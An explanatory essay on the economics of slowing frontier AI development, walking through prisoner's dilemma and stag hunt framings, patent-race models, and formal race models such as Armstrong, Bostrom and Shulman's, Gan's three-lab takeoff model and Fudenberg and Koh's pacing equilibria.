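# Coordination problems and economic incentives that could slow the development of AI

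## What does it mean to slow AI development, and why is it a coordination problem?

A few companies, called frontier labs, train artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable yet built. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A better model attracts customers and investment, but it can also create dangers, from cyberattacks to a loss of human control over the AI. Those dangers grow when developers have less time to test and correct their models. The speed of development therefore matters to rival companies and to people outside the industry, but no single company sets it.

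Rival labs may all prefer a slower pace but fail to agree on one, which makes development faster. A lab may also slow down without an agreement, because waiting costs it less than leading. Slowing development became a practical question in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

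### Four things that can slow

"AI development" covers at least four activities. Capability research is the search for better methods, and AI systems do a growing part of it. A large training run applies those methods on many thousands of chips to produce a new model. Public release gives customers access to the model, and adoption is the slower process of people and companies starting to use it. *AI as Normal Technology* similarly distinguishes invention, innovation and diffusion. In its terms, a large language model is an invention, a code editor built on one is an innovation, and diffusion begins when individuals use such tools to make simple apps.

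An incentive can slow one of these activities without slowing the others. If a lab delays a release because it fears lawsuits, its own researchers can still use the model. *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, an analysis by Fist and Khan from the Institute for Progress, a US policy organisation, observes that labs' own staff already seem to work with the best models for weeks or months before the public gets access. Since those models help to build their successors, a late release may not slow research. It may even make mutual restraint harder to sustain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose new capabilities stay hidden until deployment, and finds that a longer delay has this effect because a firm that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

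AI research can also slow down while adoption speeds up. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a lab divides its computing power between serving customers, capability research and safety research, so computing power taken from capability research can go to the other two. The model's "takeoff period" runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Halving the share of computing power that goes to research, from 50 to 25 percent, lengthens this period only from 18 months to about 22, because total computing power keeps doubling every six months and research speed rises only with the square root of the computing power it uses. Fist and Khan point out that a ban on new data centres, by contrast, would hold back both AI research and useful applications.

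The word "pacing" now dominates the debate and usually refers to capability. In Amodei's account, labs would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm it, but pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), lists a speed limit on AI that improves itself as a separate measure from pacing, and rejects an outright stop as infeasible and undesirable. Fist and Khan find the term "pacing" vague. They would first specify which kinds of automated research carry severe risks, then shift resources from those to safety work and adoption.

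### Too fast compared with what?

Any claim that AI is moving too fast or too slowly needs a benchmark. One is the pace a single firm would choose, given what its rivals do. Another is the pace all the firms would choose together to maximise their combined profit. The third is the pace that would be best for society, including customers and bystanders as well as shareholders.

Private and social choices differ because of externalities, the harms or benefits of an action that fall on someone other than the person who decides. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians who had never bought a Volkswagen. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites systems that produce intimate images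 of people without their consent, which harms the victims but not the developer. A firm tends to move faster than society would want when harms fall on outsiders, but has less reason to hurry than society has when outsiders benefit, since it cannot charge for all the good it does.

The two can cancel out. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm with no rivals releases at the socially right time only if the ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to its own liability equals the ratio of the benefit it can't capture to its own profit. In an invented example, a safe model earns the firm 10 and gives customers a further 30, while an unsafe one does 400 of damage, of which the firm pays 100. The firm then gets a quarter of the benefit and bears a quarter of the harm, so in a one-off decision both the firm and society would release the model only if the odds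 that it is safe were at least ten to one. If a court or statute cut the firm's liability to 50, the firm would release at five to one.

Competition creates another gap, between what each firm does and what would be best for all of them together. In Gan's model, three labs compete for a commercial prize that tends to go to whoever arrives early. They also share a hazard, the rate at which a disaster would occur given that it has not happened yet. (A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives a probability of about 11 percent.) Each lab considers only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. When the labs choose separately, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 percent. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario and does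 not offer them as estimates, so the size of the gap is only illustrative.

The best pace for society isn't 69 months either, because the labs' joint payoff leaves out effects on other people. Customers would gain from having better AI sooner, which is a reason for a shorter period, but the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone with no stake in a lab is a reason for a longer one.

Firms that decide separately can end up far from the choices that would maximize their joint profit. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. They find that above a critical number of firms, the firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Choi and colleagues find the opposite effect in some cases, where two competing firms release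 their systems later than would maximize their joint profit because each hopes to learn from the other's experience.

### Two labs, two games

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains how labs can end up at a pace none of them wants. Suppose Lab A and Lab B each choose once whether to slow down or to race, meaning to develop at full speed whatever the rival does. In the table below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. A payoff covers everything the lab cares about, including profit and its own survival.

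| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs. So both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed. Mutual racing is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices from which neither party gains by changing its own choice alone. A game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection, is called a prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher usually get the credit for discovering it, having had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in 1950; Albert Tucker later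 added the story of two prisoners, each tempted to confess.

Promising to slow does not help. If both labs promise and A trusts B, A gains by breaking its word, because it gets 4 instead of 3. If A does not trust B, it races to avoid being left with 1. Having one lab slow first also fails, because once A has slowed, B still prefers 4 to 3, and A, foreseeing this, never slows. In Gan's model, where labs can choose any speed, a voluntary pledge to keep to the joint pace would not hold either, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

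Changing the payoffs does work. With a penalty of 1.5 for racing, a lab that races while its rival slows gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by slowing too. If both labs race, each gets 0.5, less than the 1 it would get by slowing alone. Any penalty above 1 makes slowing the better choice in both cases, but someone must be able to detect racing and impose the penalty.

In another version of the game, mutual restraint is worth 4 instead of 3, perhaps because the labs take the danger more seriously, and racing alone is worth 3 instead of 4.

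| Stag hunt | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does best by slowing if B slows, but still does best by racing if B races. There are two equilibria, one in which both labs slow and one in which both race, and both labs prefer the first. This game is called a stag hunt, and the obstacle to restraint is a lack of trust. The name comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

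Whether lab A should slow depends on how likely it thinks B is to do the same. If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so slowing is better when *p* is above one half. This threshold depends on how badly a lab fares if it slows alone. If that payoff falls from 1 to −3, *p* must exceed five sixths, even though the two equilibria, both slowing and both racing, are unchanged. The number of labs also matters. Suppose there are six labs, one racing lab is enough to spoil the result, and each lab is 90 percent likely to slow, independently of the rest. The chance that a given lab's five rivals all slow is then 59 percent. If each lab is 85 percent likely to slow, that chance drops to 44 percent.

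Assurance can solve this game because a lab that is confident its rival will slow has no incentive to race. If A visibly slows first, B does best to follow, and A can count on that. An announcement alone is weaker evidence, because a lab that intends to race would also say it was slowing. It wants its rival to slow, since its payoff is 3 if it races alone and 2 if both race. Good assurance therefore has to be hard for a racing lab to fake.

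### Which game are the labs playing?

The labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, rather than a stag hunt, if each would still want to race once it knew that its rivals had slowed. They are usually said to be in a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes their position in July 2026 in those terms: everyone may be safer if all slow together, but a lab that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits both tables, because the lab that slows alone also does worst in the stag hunt.

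In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that a race to build AI might not be a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith imagines our country racing another to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50 percent if we build it first, 60 percent if the other country does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the other country is rushing, it makes sense for us to rush too, but if it is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk. If extinction has a value of 0 and a world led by our country has a value of 1, rushing alone is worth 0.5, and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 times the value of a world that neither country dominates. Restraint is then better if that shared world is worth more than about 0.56. But if going slowly cut the risk only to 45 percent, the shared world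 would have to be worth more than about 0.91, and a country that cared much about winning would face a prisoner's dilemma.

Labs in Gan's model face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed and would still break a pledge to hold back, so great danger alone does not turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Which game the labs are playing depends on how much danger one lab adds by speeding up while the others hold back, and how much it stands to win. Carlsmith's lone racer adds a great deal of danger, while a lab in Gan's model that speeds up slightly adds little, counts only a third of that added danger in its decision, and improves its odds of winning the prize.

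Whether either game applies depends on what the players believe about the danger. Carlsmith notes that a player who thinks the danger isn't real will race whatever others do, and would not even prefer a world in which everyone slowed. Assuring such a player that others will slow down would not change its choice. The coordination problem can also disappear if a player believes that a second racer would add enough risk of its own, because slowing can then be the best choice even against a rival that races.

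Commercial motives can have a similar effect even without fear of disaster. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate first-mover advantage (the extra profit or power gained by arriving before rivals), but concede that it may not exist. A company that enters later can free-ride on the leader's research, and it knows more about the market and the regulations. In the prisoner's dilemma table, suppose that these benefits raise the payoff for slowing alone from 1 to 2.5. A lab's best response to a racing rival is now to slow down, since 2.5 is more than 2, while its best response to a slow rival is still to race. One lab therefore races and the other slows without any agreement, but the frontier still moves at the leader's full speed.

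## Why would a company race if it would prefer that everyone slowed down?

Asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would support a pause that all his competitors joined, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange to show that rivals can want the same slower pace even if neither can bring it about.

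### Patent races

Economists studied a similar problem in the 1970s and 1980s, as a race for a patent. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979), identical firms each make a single investment in research, and the first to make the discovery takes the whole prize. The investment determines a firm's rate of discovery, meaning its chance per year of succeeding if it hasn't yet. When more firms compete, each invests less, but the discovery still comes sooner. For example, if going from two firms to four cut each firm's rate from 12 to 8 percent a year, the combined rate would rise from 24 to 32 percent and the average wait would fall from about 4.2 years to 3.1. Each firm also invests more than would maximise joint profit, because it ignores how improving its own chance of winning reduces the others' chances. Firms keep entering until competition has eliminated the profits. The model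 doesn't include any danger from the research, so the race is too fast only for the firms, and customers may benefit from the earlier discovery.

No firm in Loury's race can fall behind, because what a firm learned in the past has no effect on its chance of success today. Doraszelski (2003) calls such models memoryless. Reinganum let firms adjust their spending during the race but kept this feature. Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, found that when past research does count, a follower drops out unless it can jump ahead of the leader, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. The leader then has no rival forcing it to hurry. On this logic, AI labs race hardest while those behind can still overtake the leader.

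### The first formal model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds the risk of disaster to a model of a race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety precautions *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

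A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The letter *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same level of precautions, *s*. If one team trims its precautions by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and trimming makes those wins riskier. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or full precautions if that number is above 1.

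With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose *s* = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If hostility falls to *e* = 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk with five teams drops to 60 percent. With two teams and *e* back at 1, each team's expected payoff is 0.25, and it would be 0.5 if both took full precautions. But each would then gain by reducing its precautions a little, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

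Knowledge of capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. In the same hostile two-team race, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent once each team knows its own capability, and stays there if both capabilities are public. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues found one case in which extra teams make the race safer. It occurs when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others. Their formula gives a risk of about 2 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five when *µ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5.

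In this model, somebody always builds the AI, and no team can choose to wait. The model explains why rivals would skimp on safety to get ahead, which pushes towards faster development, but it doesn't measure how much sooner the AI arrives.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides scarce resources between reaching AGI first and making it safe. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share of the pool goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

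When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even for an AGI with negative expected value, because a firm can't escape a catastrophe by staying out. Suppose AGI has an even chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm 10, and otherwise earns the winner 8 and the losers nothing. Winning is worth −1 on average and losing is worth −5. Every firm would prefer that nobody reached AGI, an outcome worth 0. But a firm that expects someone to reach it regardless would rather win than lose, so it races. Dziuda gives essentially this explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. The explanation is less convincing for a firm whose departure would delay AGI by years, since that firm's choice affects whether the disaster happens soon.

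Bueno de Mesquita concludes in the same article that an AI company may call for regulation of the whole industry simply because it wants relief from the pressure to keep up, and not necessarily out of public spirit. That would explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it, though the model can't show that this is their motive.

In the model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI. It also makes AGI more dangerous when there are more firms than the critical number, but below that number the firms put enough of the extra resources into safety to reduce the danger. A cap on computing power would therefore slow development in both cases, but it might make AGI less safe in an industry of two or three firms.

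### What a month of delay is worth to a lab

Gan's model of three labs in a takeoff period can be used to calculate how strong the pressure to race would have to be. A lab that slows down gives safety research more time. At the assumed rate, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by nearly two thirds. Slowing down also adds hazard, because the lab spends more months at each dangerous stage. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, *V*, which is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard, added up over the takeoff period. A *V* of 1 percent means a reduction of 0.01. In the baseline, *V* is about 8.3 percent when labs race, and it falls as they slow down.

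A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if *V* is at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

The symbols have these meanings and assumed values:

- *N* is the number of labs, which is 3.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent. It measures how much less a lab values a profit that comes a month later.
- *κ* (kappa) is the sensitivity of the contest, 0.075. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year's head start multiplies them by 2.5.
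- *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to own, 0.5. Each lab has a business that it keeps if there is no catastrophe, and the prize for commercial leadership is worth three such businesses.

The formula comes from comparing what a lab gains and loses by arriving one month sooner. Its profits come a month earlier, which adds 0.25 percent to its expected payoff. Its chance of winning the prize also rises from 33.3 to about 35 percent, which adds another 2.5 percent, for a total gain of 2.75 percent.

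The lab weighs that against the extra hazard, which is a third of *V* when one lab out of three speeds up by a month. This hazard threatens all three businesses, but the lab counts only the threat to its own. It therefore keeps speeding up until a third of *V* equals 2.75 percent, or *V* equals 8.25 percent. The formula gives the same answer, since 3 × 0.25 percent + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75 percent + 7.5 percent = 8.25 percent.

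If all three labs arrive a month sooner under a common rule, no lab's odds improve. The only gain is the 0.25 percent from earlier profits, while the hazard rises by the whole of *V*. A rule that maximises joint profit would therefore slow the labs until *V* fell to 0.25 percent, a thirty-third of the level at which racing labs stop speeding up.

This difference produces the gap between an 18-month takeoff with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe and a 69-month takeoff with a 6 percent chance. Racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, while the common rule allows them 0.06 percent, which is close to a halt. Labs under the rule complete the takeoff only because their computing power grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than a year, the best version would set the research share at 7.7 percent and leave a 47 percent chance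 of catastrophe.

### How much of the gap comes from the prize?

Labs race because they are competing for the prize and because each disregards the danger to the others. Gan removes these two causes one at a time to see how much each contributes.

| Three labs | *V* at which they stop (% a month) | Research share (%) | Catastrophe probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.25 | 50 | 75 |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75 | 3.1 | 33 |
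| Racing, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.75 | 0.33 | 12 |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 | 6 |

How much of the catastrophe risk the contest for the prize seems to explain depends on which change comes first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is about 91 percent of the total drop to the 6 percent reached under the common rule. If each lab first has to count all the hazard it adds, the probability falls to 33 percent. Removing the contest afterwards lowers it from 33 to 6 percent, which is only about 39 percent of the total drop.

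The answers differ because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard will accept three times as much hazard for any given gain, including a better chance at the prize. The contest adds 7.5 percent to the level at which labs stop if they ignore the danger to others, and 2.5 percent if they take it into account. Averaged over the two orders, the contest explains about 65 percent of the gap. Removing either cause alone would slow the labs greatly, which is the more useful finding for policy.

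### Does another lab make the race faster?

In Gan's baseline, adding labs strengthens the incentive to race. The value of a month at which labs stop rises from 5.0 percent with two labs to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. The research share rises from 11 percent with two labs to 50 percent with three and 95 percent with four, the most the model allows. Each added lab is another rival to take the prize from, and it reduces the fraction of the total hazard that any one lab controls.

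*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches the opposite result. Players choose how loosely to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make a player stronger in the contest, but the chance of catastrophe depends only on the loosest player. Competition between two players creates the danger, and adding more players reduces it. With *N* players, the benefit of loosening a little is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², which is 1/4 for two players, 2/9 for three and 3/16 for four, because a small advantage seldom decides a contest among many. If the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, the expected loss hardly shrinks as players are added, because each still has its own survival to lose.

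The disagreement is about where the danger comes from. If one careless lab can cause the catastrophe, a lab that goes further than the others faces the full increase in risk, and Polborn's result applies. If every lab's work adds its own portion of risk, more labs means more portions to ignore. Gan also models a version where each lab carries a fixed hazard, and the incentive from the prize is then strongest with three labs and weakens beyond that. Individual labs may slow down as others enter, but total risk still rises in every case calculated, up to five labs.

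Polborn also shows that players who fear catastrophe may still race. If a small technical lead is decisive enough, all the players will choose the loosest restrictions, however little they value winning compared with surviving. Even when a small lead isn't decisive, it is always an equilibrium for everyone to choose the loosest restrictions, because once one player has done so, the others can't lower the risk by keeping tighter ones.

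### Lone restraint, open publication and audits

A lab that wants a slower race could slow down first. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model this can work, because a firm that credibly commits to moving cautiously gives its rivals a reason to slow down too. Gan's results are less encouraging. If one of the three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50 percent to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. If the lab makes a milder cut, to 10 percent research, its rivals stay at 46 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 68 percent.

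If one lab slows down, its rivals may even speed up. Gan finds that rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times each lab's existing business, where *N* is the number of labs, and by speeding up if it is worth less. The threshold is three times for three labs and eight times for four. The baseline has three labs and a prize of exactly three times their existing business, so a slight slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others. Whether other labs would follow one that slows down therefore depends on the size of the prize, which nobody has measured.

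Immediate publication works far better in the model. If every lab published all its capability findings as soon as it made them, all the labs would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, which would end the contest. Each lab's research would also move the single frontier that determines both its own profits and the danger to everyone, so all three labs would want the same pace, and they would choose the one the common rule would set even if there were no rule.

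In this model, open research slows progress only under strict conditions. A lab regains a head start if it delays publication or keeps any research to itself. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the findings too, and it treats the research labs give away as costing them nothing. If labs could earn money with the same computing power, each would have a reason to leave the research to the others, which would slow progress further.

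Audits that check safety without limiting speed do much less. Gan applies the model to one such voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. If its audits led every lab to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the labs would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent, because racing would be less dangerous. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if the labs made the same safety effort under a common rule on speed.

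Better safety research has a similar effect. If each month of research taught 25 percent more, the chance of catastrophe would be 63 percent if the labs kept their pace, but they would speed up and raise it to 66 percent. In the cases Gan calculates, the faster pace cancels roughly a quarter to a third of the benefit. The calculation covers only these two ways in which audits might help, and does not estimate how well auditors would catch a dangerous model.

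### Assumed inputs and where the calibration fails

None of Gan's inputs is a measurement. The 18 months, the three companies, the 75 percent and its assumed reduction to 40 percent under strict safety rules come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the discount rate, the prize share and the growth of computing power.

The estimate of how strongly the prize depends on speed deserves the most suspicion. Gan assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, calculated that the value of a month at that pace was 8.25 percent, and subtracted the 0.75 percent that the labs would require without a contest. Gan attributed the remaining 7.5 percent to the contest. The calculation therefore shows how much the prize would have to depend on speed to explain a race that fast, but it isn't evidence that the prize depends on speed that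 much.

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule still lowers it to 4 percent. The contest now explains 69 percent of the gap if it is removed first and 20 percent if it is removed second. The average is 44 percent, so labs' disregard for one another's losses becomes the larger cause.

In some cases, such as a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, the calibration fails because no value of *κ* makes labs settle at 50 percent research. The danger in a short takeoff is so concentrated in time that hurrying through it greatly reduces exposure, and a lab whose rivals chose 50 percent would do better either to slow almost to zero or to go as fast as possible. Labs still race at the maximum if *κ* stays at 0.075, and they finish a 9-month takeoff in 7 months.

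The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. A month is then worth so little that labs would put more than half of their computing power into research even if speed didn't affect who won the prize. This case is hard to dismiss because Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the danger at 5 to 10 percent. Unlike the model, those surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so the comparable figure should be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

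Two other failures concern the value of waiting. One occurs when more than about 79 percent of the hazard comes from powerful models in use rather than from training new ones, because delay then prolongs most of the danger. The other occurs when a year's pause for safety research would still leave the chance of catastrophe above about 49 percent. In the extreme case where safety research teaches nothing, delay only adds exposure, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down. The argument for a slower pace therefore depends on the belief that the extra time would produce useful safety knowledge.

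The model also leaves out the money that labs earn from customers before the takeoff ends. A lab in the model therefore loses nothing by shifting all its remaining computing power from customers to research, so the model probably exaggerates how far labs would go in the fastest races. Each lab also picks one research share and keeps it throughout, so it can't slow down in response to a rival slowing down. When firms can respond to each other, as in the models of Fudenberg and Koh, restraint by both can be an equilibrium.

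## When would self-interest lead rival companies to slow down together?

Companies that deal with each other for years can reward restraint and retaliate when a rival abandons it. In 2019 Askell and colleagues, who then worked at OpenAI, asked what would lead rival developers to cooperate on responsible development. They defined cooperation as each company testing its systems properly, and delaying a release if necessary, because it expects the others to do the same. Companies that cooperate this way can still compete on everything else.

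Five conditions make cooperation more likely, in their analysis:

- **High trust:** each company is confident that the other will cooperate.
- **Shared upside:** both gain a lot if both cooperate.
- **Low exposure:** a company that cooperates alone loses little.
- **Low advantage:** a company that cuts corners alone gains little.
- **Shared downside:** both do badly if neither cooperates.

Changing the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma table above shows how these conditions interact. With the original payoffs, a lab does better to race even if it is certain its rival will slow. But if lawsuits or lost customers cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5, a lab does better to slow whenever it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to slow too. If the payoff when both race also falls from 2 to 1.5, that threshold drops to one half.

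Trust can build on itself, because a company that sees its rival's trust growing has more reason to cooperate. It can also unravel in the same way, so a company may gain by forgiving an occasional lapse that could be an accident or misunderstanding. Repeated dealings help because a company that cooperates early earns trust and avoids retaliation. Askell and colleagues add that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a single game, with little time for trust or the threat of retaliation to influence companies.

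Examples from other industries suggest that self-interest alone is often not enough to make rivals cooperate. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which US nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's equivalent. This may be because a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose sanctions.

The five conditions show the direction of each factor's effect, but not how strong the factor has to be. Askell and colleagues also treat cooperation as a yes-or-no choice and assume that each company can tell what the other has done. A model in which companies can change speed at any moment gives more precise answers.

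### A race with a safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *a*, while its rival's progress lowers them at rate *b*. Since *a* is larger than *b*, both firms' profits grow if they advance together. Development costs nothing in the model, so a firm's only reason to slow down is the danger of a catastrophe.

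The risk of disaster depends on a safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety research and institutions can handle. The threshold rises at a fixed rate *g*, between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. A pause doesn't remove the risk immediately, because AI systems that are already too capable remain dangerous until safety catches up. In this model, pacing means developing at speed *g* so that capability stays level with the threshold.

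The hazard may rise during a race as safety falls further behind. Fudenberg and Koh therefore calculate an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual, changing hazard. They can then compare the danger of racing with its profits.

In their example, *a* is 2, *b* is 1, *g* is 0.5, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. Payoffs are total discounted profits, as a multiple of a firm's current rate of profit. If both firms pace, their profits grow at *g*(*a* − *b*) = 0.5 without risk, and each gets 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.400. If both race, their profits grow at *a* − *b* = 1, but the hazard acts like extra discounting. Each then gets 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345, so both firms prefer to pace.

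### Why slowing together is cheaper than slowing alone

When both firms slow from racing to pacing, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), which is 0.5 in the example, and escapes a hazard of 0.9. Slowing down together is worthwhile if the effective hazard is above 0.5. If it is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and joint restraint cannot last, because either firm can guarantee itself the racing payoff by racing.

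A firm that slows alone gives up more growth, because its rival keeps advancing and taking business from it. The loss is (1 − *g*)*a*, which is 1 in the example, while the hazard it can avoid is still at most 0.9. So between the two cutoffs, 0.5 and 1, pacing and racing are both equilibria. A firm wants to pace if its rival will do the same, and to race if its rival will race regardless. Above 1, racing regardless is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm with even a small lead would do better to slow down for a while.

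Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle case with a firm that starts on the safety threshold, 0.1 ahead of a rival that always races. Suppose the leader paces until the rival catches up and then races too. The rival gains on it at a rate of 0.5, so the safe period lasts 0.2 time units. The leader gets (1 − *e*<sup>−0.6</sup>)/3 = 0.150 from that period and *e*<sup>−0.6</sup> × 0.345 = 0.189 from the race that follows, for a total of 0.340, which is less than the 0.345 it would get by racing from the start. With an effective hazard of 1.2, the same slowdown would be worth 0.322 and racing 0.313, so the leader would slow down.

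When two firms are equally capable, each has even less power to slow the race alone. The hazard depends only on the more capable firm, so if one of them slows, it loses profits and the hazard stays the same. *Pacing the Frontier* describes this position, in which each company faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

The model also connects the level of danger to the simple games described earlier. Suppose that two firms start level on the threshold, face a constant hazard whenever the frontier is above it, and must each keep one speed for ever. The example's other values then give these payoffs:

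| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Race while the rival paces | Pace while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.556 | 0.303 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.256 |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.238 |

At a hazard of 0.3, the firms have no coordination problem because both prefer a race, although the public might not. At 0.9, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both would be better off slowing down together but each does better by racing, whatever its rival does. At 1.2, they are in a stag hunt, where each firm wants to slow down if its rival does but can't make the race safer by slowing down alone.

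### How the threat of a future race sustains restraint

At a hazard of 0.9, a firm that races gets 0.417 only if its rival keeps pacing for ever. In practice the rival would respond. Suppose that both firms pace until either one speeds up, and then both race for ever, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. If the rival responds at once, a firm that speeds up gets 0.345, less than the 0.400 it gets by continuing to pace.

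The threat is credible if the hazard is below the second cutoff, because once one firm is racing, the other does best to race too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, below this cutoff, firms can sustain permanent pacing exactly when both prefer it to a mutual race. They can do this without a contract or a regulator, as long as they can see each other's progress and respond to it.

Pacing is also an equilibrium if each firm responds only to the current positions, not to past moves. Firms that are level pace together. If one pulls ahead, its rival races to catch up, and the leader may wait for it.

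Throughout the middle range, both firms racing remains an equilibrium, so self-interest permits restraint but doesn't guarantee it. The outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Grace (2026) challenges the common belief that coordination to limit AI risk is infeasible in *An easy coordination problem?*. She points out that four of the people apparently giving in to the arms race say AI poses a huge, imminent risk. If their companies are in this middle range, credible assurances could be enough to end the race.

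A grim trigger could also start a race that neither firm wanted. Firms in the model see each other's progress perfectly, but a real lab might mistake a rival's efficient training run for a breach of the agreement. A milder response, such as a temporary speed-up, would limit the damage from such errors but would also be a weaker deterrent.

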